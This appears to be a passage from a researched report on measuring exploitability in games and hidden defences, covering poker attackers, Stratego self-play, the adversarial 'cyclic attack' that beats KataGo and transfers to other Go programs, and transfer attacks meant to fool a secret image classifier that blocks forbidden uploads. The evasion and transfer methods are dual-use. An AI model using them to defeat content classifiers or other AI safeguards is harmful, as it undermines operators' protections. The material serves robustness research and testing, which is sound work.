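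Local best response is still the common test for no-limit hold'em. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm used it on a program that learns its own bet sizes by playing against itself. After four days of training on one graphics card, the program was level with Slumbot, winning an average of 13.5 ± 36.7. Its result against local best response was −1,623. The researchers don't explain the sign, but they plot the figure alongside the program's match results, so it is most likely the program's loss. If so, the program loses more than twice as much as a player who folds every hand, but much less than the 4,020 that the 2016 version of Slumbot lost to an attacker with the same settings.

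The attacker in that test could bet only the pot or all in, and it waited until the third round. Other bet sizes may matter more. In early training runs, the program got worse against Slumbot while still improving against its own older versions. Kubíček and colleagues traced this to bets that had become so rare in self-play that the program was losing its ability to handle them. They made it choose actions at random 1% of the time during training so that such bets would keep occurring, but they did not test it against an attacker that could use the full range of bet sizes.

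## Stratego and other games with a great deal of hidden information

Local best response can attack a poker program because it keeps a separate probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. That is impossible in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at over 10³³. A computer that updated a billion probabilities per second would need more than two million times the age of the universe to update each one once. A hidden defence can easily have this many possible states. For example, a network of 110 machines, each of which may or may not have a sensor, has about 10³³.

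Poker programs that search during play have the same limit. DeepStack works out what to do with every hand it might hold and what the opponent could earn with every hand, so the computation grows with the number of possible hands. A program cannot avoid this by considering only the hand or pieces it actually has, because the value of a bluff depends on what the player would have done with different ones, as with the Jack and the King in Kuhn poker.

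### Learning from best responses

One way to avoid listing every private state is to build a strategy out of best responses. But if each side responds only to the other's latest strategy, the process may never end. With the two filters, the attacker responds to filter A with route 2, the defender responds to route 2 with filter B, the attacker responds to filter B with route 1, and the defender responds to route 1 by going back to filter A.

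*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, breaks this cycle by answering the opponent's average strategy:

1. Each player starts with any strategy.
2. Each player computes a best response to the average of all the opponent's strategies so far.
3. Each player adds this response to their own average and returns to step 2.

In a game with many moves, playing the average of past strategies means picking one of them at random before the game and following it to the end.

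Suppose the defender starts with A and the attacker with route 1. The attacker switches to route 2 in the second round and stays with it. The defender switches to B in the fourth round, after the attacker has taken route 2 in two of the first three. Over the four rounds, the defender has used A 75% of the time and the attacker has taken route 1 25% of the time, compared with 60% and 40% in equilibrium.

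In two-player zero-sum games, the averages approach an equilibrium, but often slowly. A new response in round 1,000 changes the average by only a thousandth, so early mistakes fade slowly. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran fictitious play with exact best responses on four small board games with hidden moves. After 512 rounds, it was still 6 to 18 times as exploitable as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in three of the games. Both methods solved the fourth almost perfectly.

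*Double oracle*, from 2003, chooses the mixture more carefully:

1. Make a short list of strategies for each player.
2. Work out how every listed strategy does against every listed strategy of the opponent, and find an equilibrium of this small game.
3. For each player, compute a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, searching all the strategies in the full game.
4. If neither response does better than the current mixture, stop. Otherwise, add the new responses to the lists and return to step 2.

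If the lists start with filter A and route 1, the first addition is route 2, the attacker's best response to A. The attacker now prefers route 2 in the small game, so the next addition is filter B, the defender's best response to route 2. The small game is then the whole game, and its solution is the 60/40 mixture.

Step 3 needs a full best response because it is also the test for stopping. A mixture can be safe against every strategy on the list and still lose badly to one that is not on it. If a weak search misses that strategy, the procedure stops too early and returns an exploitable mixture as an equilibrium. In a large game, finding a good response means training a new program, so every round is a complete machine-learning project.

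The number of rounds can also be very large. Each round adds at most one strategy per player, so a guard who must divide time between ten equally valuable terminals needs about ten rounds. In games with many moves, the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game, and Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that the number of rounds can too.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), the learned version of double oracle, trains a neural network to find each response and fills in the table by playing sample games. The network may miss the best response, and the sample games give only estimates of how the listed strategies do against each other.

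### Self-play that does not go in circles

Another approach uses less compute by training one network through play against itself. The network gives a probability for each action in the current situation. After each batch of games, a *policy-gradient* method raises the probability of actions that did better than average and lowers the others. This needs no separate best response, but without some safeguard the network can cycle through the same strategies, like the players who answer each other's latest strategy.

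*Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), published in 2023, adds two penalties. In each situation, it chooses the new strategy π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here πₜ is the current strategy, ρ is a fixed reference strategy, or "magnet", and q(a) is the estimated value of action a. KL measures how far apart two strategies are, and is zero if they are the same. In the second term, it equals Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

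- The first term is the expected payoff. On its own, it would put all the probability on the action that looks best at the moment.
- The second term pulls the strategy towards the magnet, usually an even split between all actions. This keeps the player unpredictable. A larger α makes the pull stronger.
- The third term limits how far the strategy can move in one update. A larger η allows bigger steps.

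The maximum has a simple form:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ (πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a)))^(1/(1 + αη)).

Suppose the attacker and defender both start with an even split in the filter game, with α = 0.1, η = 1 and an even split as the magnet. The attacker's values are 0.5 for route 1 and 0.4 for route 2, so the probability of route 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Regret matching moved the attacker to route 1 with certainty after one round.

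If the two players continue like this, their strategies settle, with the defender using A with probability 62% and the attacker taking route 1 with probability 45%. The pull towards an even split keeps these figures slightly off the equilibrium. Lowering α to 0.01 moves the resting point to 60.4% and 40.4%, but with η still at 1 the players would drift away from it, however close they started. With η = 0.1 they settle again. The steps therefore have to get smaller as the pull gets weaker. Unlike CFR and fictitious play, this method uses the final strategy, so it doesn't need to store or average old ones.

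Older policy-gradient methods have similar features. The most widely used, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), also rewards randomness and limits the size of each update. Even so, many researchers thought it unsuitable for games with hidden information.

### Five games with exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues tested that belief. They needed games small enough for them to compute exploitability exactly, but too large for a network to visit every situation during training. Earlier studies had mostly reported exact exploitability for games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. The five new games each have between 6 and 27 million information sets, and the researchers' program computes exact exploitability for each game in under two minutes.

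In one game, liar's dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players bid on what all four dice show. The other four games are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to move onto an occupied cell loses the turn.

The researchers compared seven learning methods. Three were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD. The others were learned versions of fictitious play, double oracle (PSRO) and CFR, plus R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each game, then reran the best five with new random starts. In total, they did 7,000 training runs of 10 million moves each.

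None of the specialised methods beat the generic ones. Here, an exploitability of 1 means that a best-responding opponent wins every game, and 0 means that it can only break even when the players take turns to start. MMD reached about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. In all four board games, 90% of PSRO settings left exploitability above 0.72, and the typical result was close to 1. Training each response for longer made PSRO worse, probably because the fixed budget then allowed fewer rounds.

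The experiments also suggest why PPO had a poor reputation. Popular software libraries set the reward for randomness between 0 and 0.01, but the best results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2. A researcher who used the usual settings would have trained a program that was too predictable, and might have blamed PPO.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter. Four of the five games are alike, and the researchers tested only one variant from each family of specialised methods, though dozens exist. Longer training or very different settings might also change the ranking. The comparison covers only learned methods. If a computer can store the whole game, CFR is still far better. Its best versions got below 0.001 in all four board games after 512 rounds.

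Fan and Farina followed up in May 2026 with an explanation for part of the remaining error. Policy-gradient methods rely on the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the player's average play in that situation. The usual estimate of this, taken from sample games, varies with the random choices that players make later. If the defender picks filter A and the attacker then plays the equilibrium mixture, the expected harm is 0.44, but a single sample game gives an estimate of either 0.2 or 0.6, depending on the attacker's route. In a single-player task, this noise fades as the program settles on the best actions, but it persists in a game with hidden information because good players keep randomising.

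Their method, VRPO, trains a second network to estimate the value of every action, and averages over the later choices instead of relying on the ones that happened to come up. This second network may see the hidden information, but only during training. These are the exploitability figures for one set of shared settings:

| Method | Abrupt dark hex | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
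| VRPO | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| PPO, with a second network that sees everything | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| PPO | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| PPG | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.116 |
| MMD | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.115 |

VRPO's exploitability is at least 17% lower than that of the next best method in each game, though it takes up to 9% more computing time per round of training. Part of this lead comes from the choice of settings. In another test, Fan and Farina varied the strength of the pull towards randomness, and when each method used its best value, VRPO's lead shrank to between 3% and 14%. With the weakest pull, VRPO was the most exploitable of the five methods in all three games. So anyone using these methods on a new game, where exploitability is unknown, could easily choose a bad setting without noticing.

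### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

Sokota and colleagues used regularised self-play to build Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players. One network arranges the 40 pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the same games. Regularisation pulls play towards randomness, and both this pull and the size of the training updates start large and shrink together. The researchers found that when they reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

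Once these networks had finished training, the researchers trained a *belief network* on their games. It estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are, given everything the player has seen. It doesn't need a list of 10³³ arrangements because it predicts one piece at a time, taking into account its guesses for the earlier ones:

P(arrangement) = P(piece 1) × P(piece 2 | piece 1) × P(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2) × …

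There are only 12 types of piece, so the program can draw a complete and plausible arrangement in at most 40 small steps. If it has already guessed that one piece is the flag, for example, it will not make another piece the flag.

Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It draws a collection of possible arrangements from the belief network.
2. For each move it is considering, it plays the game forward from these arrangements, using its own network for both sides.
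3. It estimates how good the resulting positions are and averages the estimates for each move.
4. It makes one more update of the kind it made in training, but only for the current decision, and draws its move from the resulting probabilities.

In the match against the champion, this took about 1.26 seconds per move, with 1,000 play-outs that each looked 40 moves ahead.

Search raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2,095 to 2,218. Replacing the learned beliefs with ones that assume a randomly moving opponent lowered the rating to 2,148, so the learned beliefs account for roughly half of the gain. Removing the penalty for straying far from the trained strategy lowered the rating to 1,733, much worse than with no search. The search then exploited quirks in the program's own play that other opponents do not share.

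The belief network was trained to interpret a piece's behaviour on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, whereas local best response is given the opponent's real strategy. A human who arranges pieces in unusual ways could therefore mislead Ataraxos. The researchers tried to reduce this risk by randomly switching off parts of the belief network during training, so that it would cope better with unfamiliar positions, and by keeping the search close to a strategy that does not depend on the sampled arrangements.

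Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 and used 16 graphics processors for one week, plus four for four days to train the belief network. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, which did not reach the level of the best humans, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

### What a win over the champion leaves open

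Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The match took three weeks, and Niemeijer earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, explains that the program played a fixed strategy and that Niemeijer knew it would not adapt. He could therefore look for a weakness and exploit it in later games.

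The researchers also trained a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side. Without search, it beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with three draws. He then played 50 more games against a version that arranged its pieces in the same way but also used search. Despite his practice against the first version, he lost by a wider margin, 31 to 14 with five draws.

These are much stronger tests than an ordinary match, but they do not measure exploitability. That would require computing the best possible opponent, which nobody can do for a game as large as Stratego. As in poker, a losing attack gives no useful lower bound, even if a champion played it. A weakness that takes thousands of games to find would probably not appear in 20.

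DeepNash's record shows how much a match result depends on the opponents. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a website whose players did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, where players did know, it won 19 games and lost nine, and the losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

A better test would be to train an attacker against a frozen copy of Ataraxos, whose code is public. Exact figures for smaller games give a rough idea of how well such an attacker might do. VRPO's exploitability in those games is about 0.08, which means a perfect opponent would win roughly 54% of games if there were no draws. But those games have millions of information sets and Stratego has vastly more, so Ataraxos could be more exploitable.

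Using this method on a real defence would be harder still, because the method needs a fast and accurate simulator. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion moves, and the researchers wrote software designed to run about 10 million board updates per second. If each move required a one-second response from a real chatbot or network, the same training would take about 6,600 years with one copy of that system, or more than six years with a thousand copies.

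Accuracy is an even bigger problem than speed. The rules of Stratego define every legal move, but a simulated company network, like an attack graph, may leave out routes that its designers overlooked, and a defender trained in it by self-play would not learn to guard against them. A tester who does not know how the defence works could not build an accurate simulator of it and would have to guess at a range of possible defences. The trained attacker's beliefs would reflect those guesses.

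### Partners, teams and mixed motives

Sokota and colleagues also tried their methods beyond two-player contests, on the card games Hanabi and *dou dizhu*. In Hanabi, all players share one score, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. With two players, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 78% of games. With three, it averaged 24.86 and got a perfect score in 90%. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese game, one "landlord" plays against two "peasants" who cannot see each other's hands. Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by about 0.20 points per game. Fan and Farina beat PerfectDou by 0.15 using VRPO.

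The techniques work in practice outside two-player zero-sum games, but their guarantees do not apply there. In Hanabi, the players share a goal, and the copies of Ataraxos had learned their signals together. The scores do not measure how well Ataraxos would cooperate with a stranger who uses different signals, let alone how it would deal with a player who has different goals.

The two sides in *dou dizhu* want opposite things, as in a two-player zero-sum game, but von Neumann's theorem treats each side as one player and can fail when teammates have to act separately. Suppose two guards each choose the left or the right door, and they stop an intruder only if both are at the door the intruder picks. If they toss one secret coin together, they stop half of all attempts. If each tosses a separate coin, they are both at the intruder's door only a quarter of the time, and no other independent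 choice guarantees more. The intruder, however, cannot be sure of holding them below one half, because both guards could favour the door that the intruder uses more often. This gap between a quarter and a half means there is no single value to measure exploitability against.

In general-sum conflicts, even a perfect equilibrium may not limit the harm. In the filter game, suppose again that success by route 2 is worth twice as much to the attacker as success by route 1. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender uses filter A two sevenths of the time, the attacker takes route 1 40% of the time, and the average harm is 0.44. But the attacker does equally well with either route, so it could take route 1 every time without losing anything, which would raise the average harm to 0.63.

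If self-play found this equilibrium exactly, a tester would report 0.44, but an attacker with the same aims could do over 40% more damage. The convergence results that Fan and Farina cite for regularised policy gradients cover only two-player zero-sum games, and no general theorem covers VRPO or PPO with neural networks. The cautious remedy is again to train the attacker to maximise harm, which restores the 60/40 mixture in the filter game.

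## Go programs and attackers trained against them

Training an attacker against a frozen copy of a program is much easier than training two programs against each other, because the attacker's target stays still. Suppose the defender in the filter game always uses A with 90% probability. An attacker who knows no game theory can try each route 100 times and count the successes. Attacks by route 1 will succeed about 26 times and attacks by route 2 about 56 times, so the attacker is unlikely to pick the wrong route. The attacker can treat the defender's choices as chance, like the deal in poker, so finding a best response is an ordinary problem for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn more reward.

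A program that searches during play also has less to compute when its opponent is fixed, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains. It can find the best response in one pass back through the searched part of the game tree, whereas solving a game takes many passes. It can also ignore any situation that its own cards rule out. Against an opponent who adapts, it would have to include the other cards it might have held, because the opponent's response depends on them.

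### How the attacker learns

The trained attacker of Timbers and colleagues, which won only 69% of the possible amount from a poker player who always calls, combines search with a neural network. Before each move it does the following:

1. It works out how likely each of the opponent's possible hands is, using Bayes' rule and the opponent's known strategy, and draws one hand from these probabilities.
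2. It plays the game forward from that deal. When it reaches a situation that is new to the search, the network estimates the result.
3. It adds the result to a running average for every situation along the way. Situations that differ only in the opponent's cards share one average, so the attacker cannot act on cards it has not seen.
4. After 800 such play-outs, each with a newly drawn hand, it chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

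The network learns from the attacker's own games. Training adjusts its weights θ to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. For each action a, π(a) is the share of the search's play-outs that took it and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. Local best response, the older poker attacker, uses a fixed formula instead of the network and looks only one step ahead.

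Step 1 needs a probability for every possible hidden state, which rules out games like Stratego. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming of their method.

In small games, they could compare the attacker with an exact best response. The figures in the results table are the attacker's total winnings from both seats. The "table" version stores a separate estimate for every information set instead of using a network. They trained some of the opponents with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

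| Game | Opponent | Attacker | Winnings found | Exact maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | Table | 4.72 | 4.74 | 99.6% |
| Leduc poker | Random | Network | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | Network | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
| Liar's dice | Random | Table | 1.52 | 1.56 | 97% |
| Liar's dice | Random | Network | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's dice | A2C | Network | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |

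Even after 100,000 games of training, the A2C player in Leduc poker was slightly more exploitable than a player that acts at random. An ordinary match would not have revealed this. A nearly perfect player, trained with a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, won only 30% as much from it as a best response would have.

The trained attacker missed 14% in Leduc poker, which is worrying because the game is so small. It did worse against the player who always calls, missing 31%. Timbers and colleagues point out that the older method, local best response, has an advantage against this player because it assumes that nobody will bet again, which is nearly true here. This explains why local best response did well, but not why the trained attacker missed 31%.

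Training an attacker is also slow. In Leduc poker, computing an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while training the attacker takes 150 seconds, five million times as long. The method is therefore worth using only where exact computation is infeasible.

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go have no hidden cards or pieces, so the attacker can skip step 1. The only thing it might not know is how its opponent will play. Timbers and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns these games by playing against itself, and then trained attackers against it.

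In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of AlphaZero, saved after 50,000 training steps, but no version from 100,000 steps onwards. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker lost every game at first and so never learned which moves were better. Their copy of AlphaZero could not beat Stockfish, a free chess program, above level 5, so it was beatable, or at least not dominant. The attacker therefore failed more because of how it was trained than because its target was safe.

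In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Human players remove "dead" stones, which could not escape capture, before counting, but the usual rules for computer Go count every stone still on the board. The attacker led AlphaZero into positions that AlphaZero evaluated as certain wins. Both sides then passed, and the attacker won under the computer rules. The attacker learned this exploit however much AlphaZero searched, although more search made it take longer to find. AlphaZero would have won under human rules, so this attack could look like a quirk of the scoring.

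### Attacking KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The unit of search is the *visit*, roughly one position examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move.

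The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it could not see the network's weights. KataGo did not change while the attacker trained. The attacker therefore had the same access as someone running their own copy of the program, so the defence was hardly hidden.

Training resembled ordinary self-play, with three changes:

- The attacker played against KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves.
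- When its search reached a position where KataGo would move, it took the move from KataGo's network. This ignores KataGo's own search, which would have cost too much to simulate.
- It met weak opponents first. It started against early versions, which KataGo's developers had published, and usually moved on to the next after winning more than half of its games. It then faced the latest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

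Training first against weak opponents avoids the problem that stopped the chess attacker. The owner of a hidden defence can usually supply old versions of it for this training, but an outsider may have none.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, much as in the AlphaZero games. This time the scoring rules do little to explain the mistake, because KataGo had trained under a range of rules that included these and was set to play by them. Just before the game ended, KataGo's network typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5%.

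Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,600 games against this version. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions every move hurts the player who makes it and the right choice is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up those positions.

When the researchers repeated the main attack on the repaired program, the new attacker learned a much more serious exploit. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before losing the ring. This *cyclic attack* also works on the unrepaired KataGo. It won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures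 come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%. After about half of its training, the attacker was already winning 94% of games against the repaired version at 4,096 visits.

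Amateurs easily beat the attacker, so its victories over KataGo depend on a specific flaw in KataGo rather than on general skill.

### Programs the attacker had never met

The attacker had trained with a copy of its target, which an outsider facing a hidden defence does not have. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried it, without training it further, on two other superhuman programs. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

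In these games the attacker's search still assumed that it was playing KataGo, so it often predicted its opponents' moves wrongly. *StratFormer* (2026), which trains programs to adapt to their opponents in small poker games, notes that a best response can become highly exploitable when its model of the opponent is wrong. Even different versions of KataGo had different weaknesses. As the passing attacker got better at beating the latest version, its win rate against an older version it had trained against earlier fell to about 22%.

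Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, did far better after studying the attacker's games and learning the cyclic attack well enough to use it without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. With the same attack, Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the closed-source FineArt.

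An attacker can learn the cyclic attack by playing a public program, and a skilled person can then adapt the idea to a secret program after a few attempts. This is the most important part of the case for hidden defences. The attacker needed about a million games to learn the attack, and the owner of a secret program would probably notice that many games from one opponent. A tester who had measured only the automatic transfer would have reported a success rate of 3.5% or 6.1% and missed that a person could adapt the attack.

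The transfer worked because the programs all learned by self-play in much the same way. FineArt, despite its secrecy, probably did too. An attacker who correctly believes that a hidden defence resembles a public one has a good starting point. The Go results offer less guidance about a defence built on different principles.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

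Tseng and colleagues continued this contest and tested two defences of their own. The table shows the main results, and its last column compares the attacker's total training with its target's.

| Target | Visits per move | Attacker wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
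| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All of these are cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack against the December 2023 version, the *gift attack*, which won 91% of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to its training in February 2024, but another cyclic attacker still beat the May 2024 version.

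In their first defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this cycle nine times. With a little search, each version usually beat all the attackers it had faced. But the final attacker still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker, using only 5% of the target's computing, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had some effect. It also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

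Tseng and colleagues built their other defence to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. Such a network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it may fail to track whether a large ring is safe. The new program used a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without any new training, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536. (The attacker's share of computing is so high in this case because the new program had trained only briefly.) Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play was a likely one, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never see certain positions.

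Under one of the researchers' standards, a program is *human-robust* if an ordinary player, allowed to take over a few of its decisions, could not consistently turn its defeats into wins. Every defended program failed this standard completely. Against the cyclic attacks, an amateur only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since changed to transformers itself. According to its update log, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play began to switch to them in late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, according to the log, but a September entry adds that training problems are probably still holding them back. The log contains no mention of cyclic attacks. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against newly trained attackers, and the vision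 transformer result is a reason not to assume they are safe. That program was small, however, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would solve the problem.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start in each game, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The deciding game was mostly a quiet contest over territory, with no sign of a large ring being captured. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, so even a match against the best human is weak evidence of what someone with the right attack can do.

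### When no attack turns up

Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo in the three years after its 2019 release, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these flaws in that time. Trained attackers can miss flaws too. The passing attacker failed against KataGo at 32 visits or more, which made search look like an effective defence until the cyclic attacker won at ten million visits. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the intermediate versions held up well against the attackers trained to beat them. The final attacker beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

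A failed attack therefore shows only that one training method, with one budget and one starting point, did not find an attack that works. Testers can strengthen that evidence. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains programs for zero-sum games with hidden information, runs ten attackers from different random starts and reports the best, which gives the tightest lower bound on what the worst attack could earn. It also flags any case in which the attacker earns less than the program earns against itself. In those cases the search missed a better attack, because the attacker could have done as well by copying the program.

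In Go, a copy of the program wins half of its games against the original, so the strongest attacker must win at least 50%. The win rates of 47%, 42% and 27% in the table are below this and do not raise the lower bound on the worst case. They still show a flaw in the program, because an attacker that loses to amateurs should not win any games against it.

Searching for positions that a program handles badly may take less compute than training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one such method, MADRID, which needs no training. But these positions are only dangerous if an opponent can bring them about. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to another attack on KataGo, developed at about the same time as theirs, in which researchers added stones that KataGo would not have chosen to play.

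### Training effort as a measure

Exploitability hardly distinguishes one Go program from another, because a perfect opponent beats any predictable program that makes a losing mistake, no matter how hard the mistake is to find.

Timbers and colleagues suggested an alternative measure, the amount of training an attacker needs, which Tseng and colleagues define precisely. A program's *training-compute robustness* at level p is the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins at least a share 1 − p of games while using no more computing per move than the program does. Researchers can only find an upper limit for this number, because somebody may always discover a way to train an attacker with less computing. The computing used to train the program itself is one such limit at p = 0.5, since a second program trained in the same way would win half the games. If the attacker can copy the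 program's weights, it needs no training to win half the games, so robustness at p = 0.5 is zero.

The known attack on the May 2024 version of KataGo wins 75% of games when KataGo uses 4,096 visits. Training the attacker took 3,671 processor-days on V100 graphics processors, so the robustness at p = 0.25 is at most 3,671 processor-days, or 9% of the compute used to train KataGo. The original cyclic attacker took 2,223 processor-days. Attacks now take more compute and win less often, but KataGo's training compute roughly doubled over the same period, so the attacker's compute has hardly changed as a share of KataGo's.

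Even that share overstates how much training the next attacker needs. Tseng and colleagues started from the May 2023 attacker, which accounts for 3,378 of the 3,671 days. Their extra training took only 293 days, or 0.7% of what had gone into the target. Pelrine needed only records of games, and no computer for training. If an attack takes a lot of training, that protects a program until someone does the training and publishes the result.

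The effort needed to train an attacker is the better measure for comparing two versions of a program, because it can show an improvement even when the worst attack still always wins. The harm an attack could do must still be estimated separately. The owner of a hidden defence also needs to know what happens after an attack becomes public, and how many trials on the real system an attacker would need to adapt it. In Go, the adapted attack worked very well after very few trials.

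### Attackers who defeat themselves

Go is zero-sum, so an attacker trained to win is also trained to do as much damage as possible. In a general-sum game those are different goals, and rewarding an attacker only for damage can produce useless attacks. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows this in a game where players collect coins. Attackers trained to lower the other player's score learned to collect no coins, which left every program they faced, careless or careful, with a score of zero. The scores therefore gave no information about the programs.

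The paper's training method rules out this kind of self-sabotage, and its attackers revealed real differences between the programs. This complicates the cautious advice to assume an attacker who wants only to cause damage. That assumption still gives a valid upper bound if the tester can find the worst attack, but the bound cannot help the owner choose between defences when that attack ruins them all equally. For a more useful estimate, the tester has to decide which sacrifices a real attacker would be willing to make.

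## Image classifiers that the attacker cannot query

The attackers that beat KataGo trained against a copy of it and could practise as often as they liked. An outsider who attacks an image classifier may get no practice. For example, if a website uses a secret classifier to block forbidden pictures and closes any account that uploads one, the attacker cannot experiment, so the first upload has to work.

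The usual attack is an *adversarial example*, an image with changes that people hardly notice but that make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can calculate which way to change each pixel. An attacker without them can calculate the changes on another model, the *source*, and hope that they also fool the hidden *target*. As in Go, attacks often transfer from one model to another, but *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed.

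*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who cannot query the target and knows only that it belongs to some class of models, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The attacker also has data similar to the target's training data, and can train a representative classifier from the class to practise on. The class can be as narrow as one known model or as wide as a whole family of architectures. It is like a belief without probabilities, because it contains every defence the attacker might be facing but assigns no odds to any of them.

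### A game against every classifier in the class

The attacker trains a *generator*, a network that takes an image and returns an altered version. The representative classifier trains at the same time to label the altered images correctly. They play this zero-sum game:

max_g min_f E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)]

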